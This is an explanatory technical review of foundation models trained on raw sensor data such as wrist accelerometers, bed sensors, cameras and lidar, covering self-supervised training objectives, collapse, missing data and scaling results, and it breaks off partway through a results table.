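# Foundation models trained on raw sensor data: what they learn and the risks they bring

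## What a sensor foundation model is and what counts as raw data

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021, and the best-known examples are language models, which learn from text. A sensor foundation model learns mainly from recordings made by instruments such as cameras, the accelerometers in watches and phones, or lidar scanners, which measure distance with laser pulses and produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Developers have built such models for wristbands, beds, cars and robots. Terao (2026), in *Scientific Foundation Models*, describes physicists' work on models trained directly on the output of neutrino detectors. Most neural networks in that field learn from simulations, and they can make errors where the simulation differs from the real detector.

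Sensor foundation models are attractive for much the same reason across fields. Instruments record far more data than anyone has time to annotate, and a method that learns from unannotated data can use nearly all of it.

### One recording, two uses

UK Biobank, a large British health study, collected week-long recordings from more than 100,000 people who wore wristbands with accelerometers. Yuan, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on these recordings in *Self-supervised learning for human activity recognition using 700,000 person-days of wearable data*. The recordings carry no labels for what the wearers were doing. A research group might want to detect when a wearer was walking and also estimate that person's risk of diabetes. Traditionally, the group would build two models from scratch, each with its own labelled examples. To use a foundation model instead, it would begin with a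 single long training run on the unlabelled recordings.

That run uses self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data itself. A developer can hide part of the signal and train the model to predict it. Yuan and colleagues instead altered stretches of signal by reversing them in time, shuffling their pieces, or speeding up or slowing down parts of them, and trained the model to detect each change. Because the developers made the changes themselves, they knew the correct answers without having to label the data by hand.

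After this training, the model converts any stretch of signal into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The standard input in *Inertia-1* (Xu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) is 30 seconds of wrist movement at 20 readings a second on three axes, which makes 1,800 numbers. An embedding is usually much shorter than the input. *BCG-FM* (Kjaer, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a sensor under a bed surface that picks up the body's tiny recoil at each heartbeat. It reduces a minute of signal (3,840 readings in each of two channels) to 256 numbers. The individual numbers don't have to mean anything to a person, as long as similar stretches of signal get similar lists.

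To recognise walking, the group can now fit a linear probe, a simple linear predictor that it trains on the embeddings while leaving the model unchanged. For an embedding with entries $e_1$ to $e_n$ the probe computes

$$s = w_1e_1 + w_2e_2 + \dots + w_ne_n + b$$

and reports "walking" when $s$ is above zero. The training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and a modest number of labelled examples is often enough. Because the probe is so simple, it can succeed only if pretraining has already laid the information out in an accessible form. A failed probe is weaker evidence, since the information might be present in some arrangement that a weighted sum cannot pick out.

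The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the pretrained model further on data for one task. Yuan and colleagues got better results on all eight of their test datasets by fine-tuning every layer than by fine-tuning only the last ones. *Temporal Step Supervision for Robust Step Counting from Wearable Accelerometers* reports that Small and colleagues counted steps with an average error of 12.5% by fine-tuning a model pretrained on the same UK Biobank recordings. After fine-tuning, a good score no longer shows what the model had learned before it was trained on labels.

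Predicting disease risk takes one more step, because the label applies to a person rather than a 30-second window. Xu and colleagues leave the pretrained model unchanged and train an extra component that pools the embeddings of many windows into one prediction for a day. For most of their tasks, Kjaer and colleagues average the embeddings of a sleeper's minutes into one per night, average those into one per person, and fit a linear probe to the result.

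### What the instruments put out

An accelerometer gives three numbers per reading, one for each of three perpendicular directions, often a hundred times a second. Even when still, it registers the pull of gravity, so its output shows how the device is tilted. An optical pulse sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the amount that returns rises and falls with each heartbeat. The sensor outputs only these light measurements, and software calculates the heart rate from the spacing of the peaks. A camera produces a grid of brightness values many times a second. A lidar produces a list of points, each with a position in space and usually the strength of the reflection. The list has no natural order or fixed length.

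Sensor data does not closely resemble text. Written sentences are made of units that people invented to carry meaning, and a language model's developers can split them into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Sensor values are continuous, and the difference between two neighbouring readings usually means nothing. They come with no predefined vocabulary, so developers have to invent one. In *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2026) find many solutions in use: fixed windows of signal, statistics over a minute or an hour, pictures of the frequencies present, and codebooks that replace each stretch of signal with the nearest entry from a finite list.

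The signal also depends on where and how the sensor is worn. The same walk produces different signals at the wrist and at the ankle, and turning a watch around changes which axis registers which movement. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper arguing for large general models of wearable data, claims that these effects of placement and body shape have no equivalent in text or vision datasets. That seems right for text but is too strong for vision, since moving a camera from a car's roof to its bumper changes every picture it takes.

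Raw sensor data also has gaps, because people take watches off to charge them, sensors lose contact with the skin, and devices switch functions off to save power. Some gaps are informative. A lidar pulse that meets nothing within range produces no return, so open space appears in the data as missing returns.

Labels are perhaps the most awkward difference. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a dog, but hardly anyone can tell from an accelerometer's three wavy lines whether the wearer was cooking or cleaning. CAPTURE-24, a widely used collection of wrist recordings, therefore relies on camera images for its labels. *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Three Literature Algorithms for Physical Activity Endpoints* describes how 151 adults wore a wrist accelerometer for about a day, along with a camera round the neck that took a picture every 20 to 40 seconds. Trained annotators then used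 the pictures to label 2,562 hours of movement, though they could miss anything that began and ended between two pictures. Camera images and lidar scans are easier to label because a person can draw a box round a cyclist, although this is slow. A future illness isn't visible in any of these recordings, so that label has to come from a questionnaire, a laboratory test or a medical record.

### Degrees of rawness

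Raw data are recordings close to what the instrument outputs, before anyone summarises them into features such as steps per minute. This definition allows some processing. Yuan and colleagues start from accelerometers that typically take 100 readings a second and resample everything to 30, because most human activities involve frequencies below 10 cycles a second and, under sampling theory, the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency of interest. Many large health studies go further and release only the overall size of the acceleration, $\sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2}$, which saves storage and reduces the privacy risk but loses the direction. Xu and colleagues found that models given all three axes did consistently better.

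Kjaer and colleagues describe their bed recordings as raw waveforms, which they are compared with most data in the field, but the developers still process them before training. The sensor takes 500 readings a second, and the model receives 64. The developers also split the signal into a slow part for breathing and a fast part for the heart, then rescale each minute of each part to the same average and spread. This rescaling removes information about the signal's absolute strength, but the processed data still contains individual heartbeats.

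Google's large wearable models do not train on raw readings. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, whose input is 34 one-minute summaries of data from five sensors. The raw readings are permanently lost because keeping them would use battery life and storage. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this loses beat-to-beat detail and movements shorter than a second. Some of the 34 inputs are themselves the outputs of other algorithms. A classifier supplies the sleep stages, and a small neural network converts the optical signal into a blood-oxygen value. If either is wrong, the foundation model receives the error as if it were a measurement. Erturk and colleagues, whom Cai and colleagues cite, move even further from the raw readings by training on 27 measures that experts selected.

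All this makes dataset sizes hard to compare. SensorFM's training data cover about two billion hours, a thousand times as many as BCG-FM's two million or so. But SensorFM's data contain 34 summary values per minute, or 2,040 an hour, while BCG-FM's bed signal has 64 readings a second, or 230,400 an hour. Ignoring gaps, SensorFM's dataset therefore holds only about nine times as many numbers. Neither count is the correct one, because hours indicate how much of life the data cover and the number of readings indicates how finely they cover it.

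Camera and lidar data are also processed before a model receives them. Each light-sensitive spot on a typical camera chip measures only one colour. The camera's processor fills in the missing colours from neighbouring spots, corrects the tint, reduces noise, narrows the range of brightness and often compresses the file. Many of these steps are meant to make the picture look right to people. A lidar device calculates each point by converting the travel time of a pulse into a distance. Developers then usually group the points into small cubes to give the network a regular grid, which may blur or remove detail smaller than a cube.

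A model can't learn from information that earlier processing removed, so "trained on raw data" means little without the sampling rate and a list of the processing steps. But processing can also help. Cai and colleagues point out that low-level signals keep noise and motion artefacts along with fine detail, while derived measures are steadier and easier to interpret. Low-level signals are usually preferable for tasks that depend on the detail of a single heartbeat, and derived measures for tasks that depend on a month of sleep.

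### Models with and without text

Sensor models differ in how much language goes into them, and three names will be useful.

Sensor-only models, such as those of Yuan et al., Xu et al. and Kjaer et al., use no text at any stage. They output embeddings or predicted signals, so someone has to add a probe and supply labels before the word "walking" can be an output.

Text-aligned models learn from pairs of recordings and descriptions. Usually, one network embeds the signal, another embeds the text, and training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. SensorLM does this for wearable devices and IMU2CLIP for motion sensors. A user can then search recordings by typing a phrase, or recognise an activity without labelled examples of it. Sensor recordings rarely come with descriptions, so developers often generate the descriptions automatically, and the model learns the generator's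 errors.

Developers build extended language models by attaching a network to a language model trained on text. The network converts sensor input into a form the language model can process alongside words. SensorLLM and LLaSA do this for motion data. In robotics, the same approach leads to vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction in words and output robot movements.

Language models extended with sensor data do not fit the phrase "rather than text" well, because they were trained on text first, and usually on far more of it than the sensor data that followed. If a robot controlled by one of these models handles a glass more gently than a brick, the difference may come from demonstrations with glasses or from millions of sentences in which glasses break, and the behaviour alone does not show which. Many of these systems are therefore not sensor foundation models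 in the strict sense, since instrument recordings do not make up most of their training data. They are still included here because they are one of the main ways in which sensor input becomes physical movement.

Published definitions are looser. Cai and colleagues count models both with and without language as "large sensor models". Bian and colleagues accept a language model as a foundation model for activity recognition if it has a reproducible way of receiving sensor data and works across several tasks, which excludes a hand-written prompt for a single dataset. They explicitly include models that receive sensor data as formatted text and whose weights never change. This makes the term very broad, since a model that has never trained on a sensor recording could qualify. The groups are also harder to separate in finished products. SensorFM itself is sensor-only, but its developers also feed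 its predictions to a language model that writes health summaries.

### When a sensor model earns the name

Bian and colleagues reviewed 132 papers on recognising human activity from sensors other than cameras. Their definition asks for more than the Stanford one, which requires broad training data and adaptability to many tasks. A foundation model in their field must also generalise across sensor types, body placements, users, devices and environments. They propose six criteria:

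1. The training data cover many users, devices, placements, settings and stretches of time.
2. Performance holds up on new people, devices and datasets, with few or no new labels.
3. Developers can add another kind of sensor without rebuilding the model, and the model copes when a channel is missing.
4. Pretraining needs few labels. Bian and colleagues regard this as typical, not compulsory.
5. Small add-on components are enough to redirect the model to a new task.
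6. One pretrained core serves many purposes, including some for which nobody trained it, such as estimating step counts from embeddings of walking.

Anyone can check the first and fourth from a description of how the model was built. The second and sixth are results, so we can say a model meets them only as far as it has been tested. The survey sets no pass mark. Its 1-to-7 scores for 14 systems are judgements by Bian and colleagues, who offer them as a qualitative comparison, not a ranking.

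BCG-FM can reasonably be called a foundation model. It learned without labels from overnight recordings of 136,575 people, and its unchanged embeddings are used to estimate age and detect several diseases. But all its training data come from one company's bed sensor, and the evidence that it transfers elsewhere rests on three outside groups of 46 to 128 people. Calling it a foundation model therefore doesn't imply that it would work well with another company's sensor.

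### From hand-made features to pretrained models

For a long time, engineers cut a movement signal into windows, calculated hand-chosen features such as the average, variance and dominant frequency, and passed these to a conventional classifier. Deep neural networks later learned their own features from labelled signals, but labels were scarce in this field and the gain was less clear than in image recognition. As late as 2024, Yuan and colleagues found that on all but the largest of their eight datasets, a random forest, which is a classifier that combines many decision trees, beat a neural network trained from scratch. The same network with self-supervised pretraining beat both on all eight.

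Bian and colleagues trace the foundation-model approach in activity recognition to LIMU-BERT, a 2021 model that adapted the pretraining of the language model BERT to motion signals. Most of the studies they reviewed date from 2024 or later. Cai and colleagues describe a similar progression through four generations: statistical models, neural networks, pretrained models and large sensor models. They define large sensor models as foundation models trained on large-scale data from several kinds of wearable sensor.

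That last generation is partly a forecast. Cai and colleagues expect sensor models to improve predictably as data and model size grow, as language models have, but they acknowledge that the demonstrations so far have mostly used similar hardware worn in the same place. They say it is still an open question whether the pattern holds across a real mixture of devices and body positions.

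## How a model learns from signals that nobody has labelled

To train a model, a developer needs a target, which is a value that the model's output should match. Software measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce it. In self-supervised learning, the target comes from the recording. There are several ways to make one, and the choice affects what the embedding contains.

### From a stream to a list of vectors

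A wrist accelerometer that takes 20 readings a second on each of three axes produces 600 readings per axis in 30 seconds. A developer can cut those 30 seconds into one-second patches, each holding 20 readings per axis, or 60 numbers in all. The network multiplies the 60 numbers by a matrix of learned weights to get a vector of fixed length, often a few hundred numbers. Developers call this vector a token, by analogy with the word pieces that a language model processes. The network then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the sequence, because the token doesn't record it.

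Patch length is a compromise between computation and detail. One-reading patches would give 600 tokens. A transformer, a common type of network for this work, compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. Very long patches combine several movements into one vector. Xu and colleagues used half-second patches for the Inertia-1 experiments. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) used whole days of 26 minute-by-minute smartwatch measures and cut each measure into ten-minute patches, which makes 3,744 tokens a day.

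Many methods next hide some of the tokens. Hiding 80% of the 30 leaves 6 visible and 24 to predict. If only one second were missing, the model could predict it fairly well by joining up the signal on either side, and would learn little. Hiding most of the window also saves computation, since 6 tokens need 36 comparisons and 30 need 900. The best proportion varies. The masked model in Inertia-1 hides 40% of its 60 half-second patches, which is also 24 patches but only 12 seconds of signal.

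### Filling in the missing readings

In masked reconstruction, an encoder turns the visible tokens into embeddings, and a second network, the decoder, uses them to predict the readings in the hidden patches. Training minimises the mean squared error

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_p - x_p \rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_p$ the actual readings in patch $p$ and $\hat{x}_p$ the predicted ones. In the example the sum runs over 24 patches of 60 numbers each. Afterwards, developers who only want embeddings throw the decoder away.

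The model keeps whatever helps it fill the gap. If the visible seconds contain a regular arm swing, it can work out the pace and phase of the stride and continue them. Training does little to preserve features that affect the signal only slightly, because squaring the errors gives large variations far more weight than small ones. Suppose that changes in a watch's tilt move the readings by about 1 g (the pull of gravity) and a slight tremor moves them by 0.05 g. Missing the tilt adds roughly 1 to the squared error, about 400 times as much as the 0.0025 added by missing the tremor. A model with limited room in its embedding will therefore keep the tilt, even if the tremor would be more useful to a doctor.

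Training with squared error also pushes a model towards predicting averages. If a hidden reading is equally likely to be +1 or −1, predicting 0 always gives a squared error of 1, while predicting +1 gives 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. Reconstructions of unpredictable detail therefore come out too smooth.

Developers can change what the model has to reconstruct. In *Wavelet-Driven Masked Multiscale Reconstruction for PPG Foundation Models*, Thukral, Tanade and colleagues (2026) split each ten-second optical pulse recording into one slow band and three finer ones before hiding 75% of the patches. They used the Haar wavelet, which replaces each pair of neighbouring readings with their average and their difference (apart from a scaling factor), then does the same to the averages. Fine detail then has its own patches, separate from the much larger slow wave. On 14 classification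 tasks, the resulting embeddings had an average AUROC of 66.7 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), compared with 65.5 when the model reconstructed the unsplit waveform. This gain is small compared with the uncertainty. On one blood-pressure task, the new model's score ranged from 58.9 to 95.1 depending on which people were in the test group.

Next-step prediction hides only the future. The model receives the patches in order and predicts each one from those before it, so 30 patches give 29 predictions:

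$$L = \frac{1}{29}\sum_{t=1}^{29} \lVert \hat{x}_{t+1} - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ depends only on patches 1 to $t$. Language models train in much the same way, except that they choose among word pieces and this model outputs readings. The model can lower its loss by keeping information that helps predict what happens next, such as how fast the arm is already moving, but keeping parts of the past that no longer make a difference does not help. Slow signals can make the task too easy. Skin temperature barely changes from one minute to the next, so a model can get a very low error by copying the last patch.

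### Comparing whole recordings

Contrastive learning does not involve predicting readings. The developer makes two versions of a window, perhaps by adding noise to one and rescaling the other, and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings while keeping the embeddings of other windows at a distance. The usual loss is InfoNCE:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

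Here $s_+$ is the similarity between the two matching embeddings, $s_j$ is the similarity to the $j$th non-match, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates differences between the similarities.

Suppose the match scores 0.8, two non-matches score 0.6 and 0, and the temperature is 0.2. Dividing each score by the temperature and taking the exponential gives $e^4 \approx 54.6$, $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^0 = 1$. The match's share of the total is 54.6 out of 75.7, or 72%, so the loss is $-\log 0.72 \approx 0.33$. Nearly all of the loss comes from the non-match at 0.6, so training mainly teaches the encoder to tell that window apart from the original. If the encoder gave all three windows the same embedding, the match's share would fall to a third and the loss would rise to $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

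Larger batches make the matching task harder because they contain more non-matches. Kjaer and colleagues trained BCG-FM, the bed-sensor model, with different batch sizes and used a linear probe on its embeddings to estimate people's ages. The average error was 4.4 years with batches of 384 pairs and 3.8 years with batches of 4,096.

A contrastive model keeps features that the two versions share and that distinguish them from the other windows, and discards whatever the alterations change. Pairs can also come from unaltered recordings. Kjaer and colleagues match one minute of a person's sleep with a minute from a different night, up to 90 days apart. This favours traits that last for months, such as age or a chronic heart condition, over anything peculiar to one night, so a model trained this way might be a poor choice for noticing a fever. Two strangers who are both walking count as a non-match,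 so the loss pushes their embeddings apart, even though a user may want "walking" to look the same for everyone.

Self-distillation does without non-matches. Two copies of the encoder, a student and a teacher, receive differently altered versions of the same window, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. Training never corrects the teacher directly. After each step, its weights $\theta$ move slightly toward the student's:

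$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

BCG-FM, which combines a contrastive loss with a slow teacher, uses $m = 0.99$. At that setting, the teacher's old weights still make up about 37% of its current weights after 100 steps. The teacher is therefore a running average of recent students and changes more smoothly than they do.

In DINO, a well-known version of self-distillation, both networks turn their embeddings into probabilities over a large set of categories with no predefined meaning. The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, where $p_k$ is the teacher's probability for category $k$ and $q_k$ is the student's. For the Inertia-1 version, Xu and colleagues add noise, rescale the signal, hide 30–60% of the recording's duration and sometimes remove an axis. The student must match the teacher despite these changes, so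 it learns features that it can recover from a partial and noisy recording. The exact strength of the signal doesn't help it do this, because rescaling makes that strength unreliable.

### Predicting embeddings, and how training can collapse

The joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, also has the model fill in something hidden, but the target is an embedding of the hidden part. In the notation of *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), an encoder $f$ embeds a context $x$ and a target $y$, and a predictor $g$ estimates one embedding from the other:

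$$z_x = f(x), \quad z_y = f(y), \quad \hat{z}_y = g(z_x, c), \quad L = d(\hat{z}_y, z_y)$$

In the wrist example, $x$ is the 6 visible seconds, $y$ is the 24 hidden ones, and $c$ specifies which seconds the predictor should predict. In a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, $c$ can be an action such as a turn of the steering wheel. The distance $d$ is often the squared error again.

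Researchers do this because most of what a camera records is irrelevant to most uses of the recording. A 64-by-64-pixel colour picture contains 12,288 numbers, while the survey *World Models* (2026) gives 32 to 256 as a typical size for a compressed version. A model that has to predict every pixel will use some of its capacity on the texture of the road and the angle of the light, which are predictable but may not be useful. It also cannot predict some details, such as electronic noise in the camera chip or the flicker of leaves, so some error remains however long it trains. A JEPA encoder can lower its loss by leaving the flicker out of both embeddings.

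JEPA training keeps the information in one part of a recording that helps predict another part, and discards the rest. The information it keeps isn't always useful. If a watch is strapped on at an odd angle, for example, the angle is the same in the visible and hidden seconds, so it is easy to predict and the loss doesn't penalize the encoder for keeping it.

A model that produces its own targets can also make them trivial. Suppose the encoder outputs all zeros for every input. The predictor then only has to output zeros to make the distance zero, so the loss is perfect although the embedding contains no information. This failure is called collapse, and self-distillation risks it too. Masked reconstruction avoids it because its target is the signal the instrument recorded, which the model cannot change. In partial collapse, the embedding's entries vary but mostly repeat one another, so 256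 numbers might carry no more information than ten.

Developers have several remedies:

- Non-matches make a constant embedding expensive. It cost 1.10 in the InfoNCE example, where the better embedding cost 0.33.
- A slow teacher keeps the target from moving to meet the student. A constant output would still get a perfect score, so this makes collapse less likely without ruling it out. DINO also subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, which stops one category from winning for every input.
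- A penalty can force the embeddings to spread out. VICReg penalises entries that vary too little across a batch and pairs of entries that vary together. SIGReg pushes the whole set of embeddings toward a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. BCG-FM's training includes a small penalty called KoLeo for embeddings that sit too close to their nearest neighbour.
- An encoder from an earlier model, left unchanged, cannot collapse. It also cannot adapt to the new data.

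*CF-JEPA* (2026) lists world models that use each of the last two methods. PLDM uses a VICReg loss, LeWorldModel uses a SIGReg loss, and DINO-WM uses a pretrained encoder.

### Gaps in the record

None of the 1.6 million day-long records used to train LSM-2 was complete. On average, 49% of a record was missing, even after the developers discarded those with more than 80% missing.

The usual fix is imputation, which means filling each gap with an estimate, such as a straight line between the values on either side. The encoder then processes the straight line as if it were a measurement. Xu and colleagues avoid this in LSM-2 by treating a real gap as one more hidden patch. A patch is hidden if it was missing from the start or if the training procedure has hidden it:

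$$M = M^{\text{inherited}} \lor M^{\text{artificial}}$$

If the watch in the 30-second example lost contact for 10 seconds, training might hide another 14, leaving 6 visible. The encoder processes only those 6. The decoder produces values for the other 24, but the loss counts only the 14 hidden seconds, since nobody knows the true values for the 10 missing ones.

Computers process many records at once and work fastest when all the records have the same length, but the number of real gaps varies between records. LSM-2 therefore removes half of the tokens from every record and has the transformer ignore any hidden tokens that remain.

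The artificial gaps imitate the ways wearables lose data. In some records, the procedure hides 80% of the patches at random, as if noise had spoiled them. In others, it hides all the signals in half of the time slots, as if the wearer had taken the watch off. In still others, it hides half of the signals for the whole day, as if the watch had switched those sensors off.

Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones helped. When they stopped treating real gaps as hidden patches, the error in filling an hour-long gap rose from 0.45 to 0.62, and the F1 score for recognising activities, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.474 to 0.445. When they kept this step but hid patches only at random, the model became slightly better at filling random patches and worse at everything else they measured, with an error of 0.58 on the hour-long gap. A model seems to get good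 at filling the kind of gap it is trained on.

The researchers also tested the models with a sensor removed after training. Without the accelerometer, the F1 score for activities fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for LSM-2 and to 0.14 for its predecessor LSM-1, which was trained on imputed data. Both scores are too low for most uses, but LSM-2 held up better in 11 of the 12 situations tested. All the data came from similar devices with similar patterns of gaps, so LSM-2 could still do badly on a device that fails in a different way.

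Even when the encoder ignores missing patches, it could learn when people take their watches off, because each visible patch comes with its time of day. Those habits might reflect a person's sleep or health, but that link might no longer hold once a new battery changes when people charge their watches.

### Alterations that suit one sensor and not another

Contrastive learning and self-distillation usually depend on altering a recording without changing its meaning, and it is easy to choose the wrong alterations. Mirroring a photograph of a dog doesn't change what it shows, but reversing a recording of someone sitting down makes it look like someone standing up. Rescaling an optical pulse signal does little harm for many purposes, because its strength depends partly on how tightly the watch is worn, but rescaling an accelerometer signal can make a run look like a walk. Rotating an accelerometer's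 three axes at random helps a model ignore how the watch is strapped on, but it also removes the tilt information that helps distinguish lying down from standing.

The effect of altering a signal also depends on the training objective. Yuan and colleagues trained their model to detect whether a signal had been reversed, so its embeddings had to record the direction of time. A contrastive model trained to match a signal with its reversed copy learns to ignore that direction.

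Kjaer and colleagues, who developed BCG-FM at the company that makes the bed sensor, report that alterations used for optical pulse signals did not transfer to the bed sensor's signals. Their published test did not directly cover those alterations. It used four others chosen to imitate faults in a bed sensor (clipped peaks, leakage between channels, random noise and short dropouts). The average error in estimating age was 7.19 years without alterations, 7.33 with light ones and 7.35 with stronger ones. The difference is about 2%, and they give no margin of error. They also report an error of 4.37 years elsewhere for the same batch size, and do not explain why the baseline in this test is so much higher. The results suggest that the four alterations didn't help, but are weak evidence that they do harm.

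The explanation is still plausible, because posture, breathing and contact with the mattress change the signal from night to night. Pairs from different nights therefore contain natural variation that artificial changes would only imitate.

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting without labels, more data cannot make up for badly chosen alterations. The paper studies linear models on data made of a few important features plus irrelevant noise, with alterations that resemble the noise to an adjustable degree. A model trained on labels learns to ignore the noise once it has enough examples, whatever the alterations, because examples with the same label differ in their noise. Without labels, both reconstruction and embedding methods need alterations that resemble the noise closely enough, even with unlimited data.

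### Predicting the recording or its embedding

The best-known advocate of predicting embeddings is Yann LeCun, who left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs to develop world models. He proposed JEPA as an alternative both to predicting pixels and to the compromise used in the Dreamer series of world models, which predict compressed states but learn the compression by reconstructing pixels.

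His side's best argument concerns details that nobody can predict or needs to predict. A car's model should predict that a cyclist may swerve, but it doesn't need to predict the position of each leaf behind her. A generator trained on squared error will blur the leaves because it produces an average of the possible futures. Newer generators avoid the blur by producing one possible future, but they still use capacity on generating the leaves.

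Van Assel and colleagues make this argument more exact. In their linear setting, the better method depends on how strong the irrelevant features are. Suppose only one feature is important. If every irrelevant feature varies less than that one, reconstruction needs less carefully chosen alterations than methods that match embeddings. The reverse holds if every irrelevant feature varies more. They also compared deep networks on photographs corrupted by coarse pixels, random noise or blur. Between the mildest and harshest levels of corruption, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 25.1% on average for a masked reconstruction model, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, another embedding method. Testing with linear probes may favour the embedding methods, since reconstruction models often need fine-tuning to do their best.

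Nobody knows during pretraining which details will be needed later, which is an argument for training models to generate observations. If an encoder drops a faint tremor because it was hard to predict, nobody who later uses those embeddings can recover it. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) counts it in JEPA's favour that the learned target encoder determines how abstract the target is. This is convenient if the encoder settles on the right level of abstraction, but it is hard to tell when it hasn't.

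Reconstruction also lets developers compare models directly, by their errors in predicting the same heart-rate readings. The losses of two JEPA models are not directly comparable, because a JEPA's loss can fall when its predictions improve or when its targets become easier. With the same training data, the largest version of SensorFM, Google's model for wearable data, had a 31% lower reconstruction error than the smallest. Narayanswamy and colleagues found that its AUROC on health classification tasks was also higher, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower reconstruction error may not have caused the better classification, since both improved with model size, but it was a usable guide to progress.

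Some users want the observations themselves, which a reconstruction model can provide, for example by filling the gaps in a day's heart rate data. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which takes the JEPA approach, describes generative world models as learned simulators that produce future observations in response to actions. A person can see that a pedestrian has vanished from a generated video, but would need a probe or a decoder to check an embedding in that way.

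Models on LeCun's side of the argument can also compress too much. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives a trade-off in the number of entries in the embedding. An embedding with too few entries cannot represent what a planner needs, but adding entries makes the model harder to learn from limited data.

In two comparisons on wearable data, reconstruction did better than methods that match embeddings. Xu and colleagues compared LSM-2, a reconstruction model, with SimCLR, a contrastive method, and with DINO and MSN, which also match embeddings. With linear probes, LSM-2 had an F1 score of 0.651 for detecting high blood pressure, and the other three scored between 0.487 and 0.512. For recognising activities, LSM-2 scored 0.474 and the others about 0.10. The other three had trained on imputed data, but so had LSM-1, another reconstruction model, which scored 0.640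 and 0.470 on the same tasks. Imputation therefore probably doesn't account for most of the gap, but the way the data was altered in training might. Xu and colleagues trained the other three to match a day of data with a version that could be noisy, rescaled or reversed in time, and reversal puts the evening before the morning. Thukral and colleagues found a smaller difference on pulse signals, where plain masked reconstruction averaged 65.5 and three embedding-matching methods averaged between 62.6 and 63.9.

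Under Van Assel and colleagues' rule, reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant variation is weak, and these results may fit that rule better than they first appear to. LSM-2 takes one-minute summaries as input, and averaging has already removed most of the noise from them. Thukral and colleagues filter their pulse signals and discard the worst segments. Street video contains a lot of irrelevant variation, and the largest efforts to predict embeddings, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, have been in video. The fit isn't perfect, because the Inertia-1 experiments used lightly processed movement signals and no single objective was best on every task.

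## What models learn from accelerometers and other body-worn sensors

Developers of wearable models claim that the embeddings learned in pretraining improve as models and datasets grow, that one model can serve many tasks, and that it can handle devices and body positions absent from its training data. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, models might get steadily better at interpreting data from one company's watches as they grow, but remain useless with another company's.

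### Five million wearers

Google's SensorFM, which appeared in May 2026, is the most extensive attempt to show that scale helps and that one model can serve many tasks. Narayanswamy and colleagues sampled ten weeks of data from each of five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch wearers in more than 100 countries. They built models in four sizes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and trained each size on data from 5,000, 50,000, 500,000 and five million people.

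The SensorFM paper gives the amount of data as both about two billion hours and more than a trillion minutes, but two billion hours is only 120 billion minutes. Its description of the dataset does not explain the difference. The training set contains about 175 million day-long samples, and multiplying these by 1,440 minutes and by five sensors gives 1.26 trillion, so the larger figure may count each sensor separately and include the gaps in the data. The smaller figure fits the paper's claim that SensorFM's data has 50 times the volume of an Apple dataset with 2.5 billion hourly summaries, since 120 billion is 48 times 2.5 billion.

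To test the embeddings, the researchers fitted linear probes for 35 tasks, using data from 13,985 people in three American studies. The tasks included estimating age and weight and detecting smoking, depression, diabetes and insulin resistance. For each person, the researchers took the mean and standard deviation of the embeddings over all available days and compressed the result to 50 numbers. They trained each probe on four-fifths of the people, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group.

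Twenty of the tasks have yes-or-no answers, and the main measure for these is the AUC ("area under the curve", also called the AUROC). For diabetes, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with diabetes than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing therefore gets 0.5, while SensorFM's largest model gets 0.763.

When a condition is rare, a model can have a respectable AUC and still be a poor screening test. The same model has an AUC of 0.712 for diagnosed cardiovascular conditions, which only 2.3% of the people in that test had, but its F1 score is 0.108. F1 is low if most of the people a model flags are healthy or if it misses most of those who are ill.

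In the other 15 tasks, the model predicts a number, and its score is the correlation between predicted and true values, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The largest model reaches 0.92 for age, with an average error of 3.9 years, but only 0.45 for a depression score and 0.27 for triglycerides, a kind of fat in the blood. A correlation of 0.27 means the predictions account for about 7% of the variation in triglycerides between people.

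### How much scale helps

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the amount of data, parameters or computation. A common form is

$$L(N) = aN^{-b} + c$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve. If $c$ is close to zero, every doubling of $N$ cuts the error by the same percentage. Google researchers made the first claim of a scaling law for wearable data in 2024, for an earlier model called LSM that they trained on 40 million hours. It remained unclear whether a lower error in reconstructing signals would reliably bring better predictions about health.

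SensorFM's results make it possible to look at model size and data separately. The table gives the average AUC over the classification tasks.

| People in training data | 0.14 million parameters | 0.93 million | 7.3 million | 111 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.664 | 0.687 | 0.690 | 0.634 |
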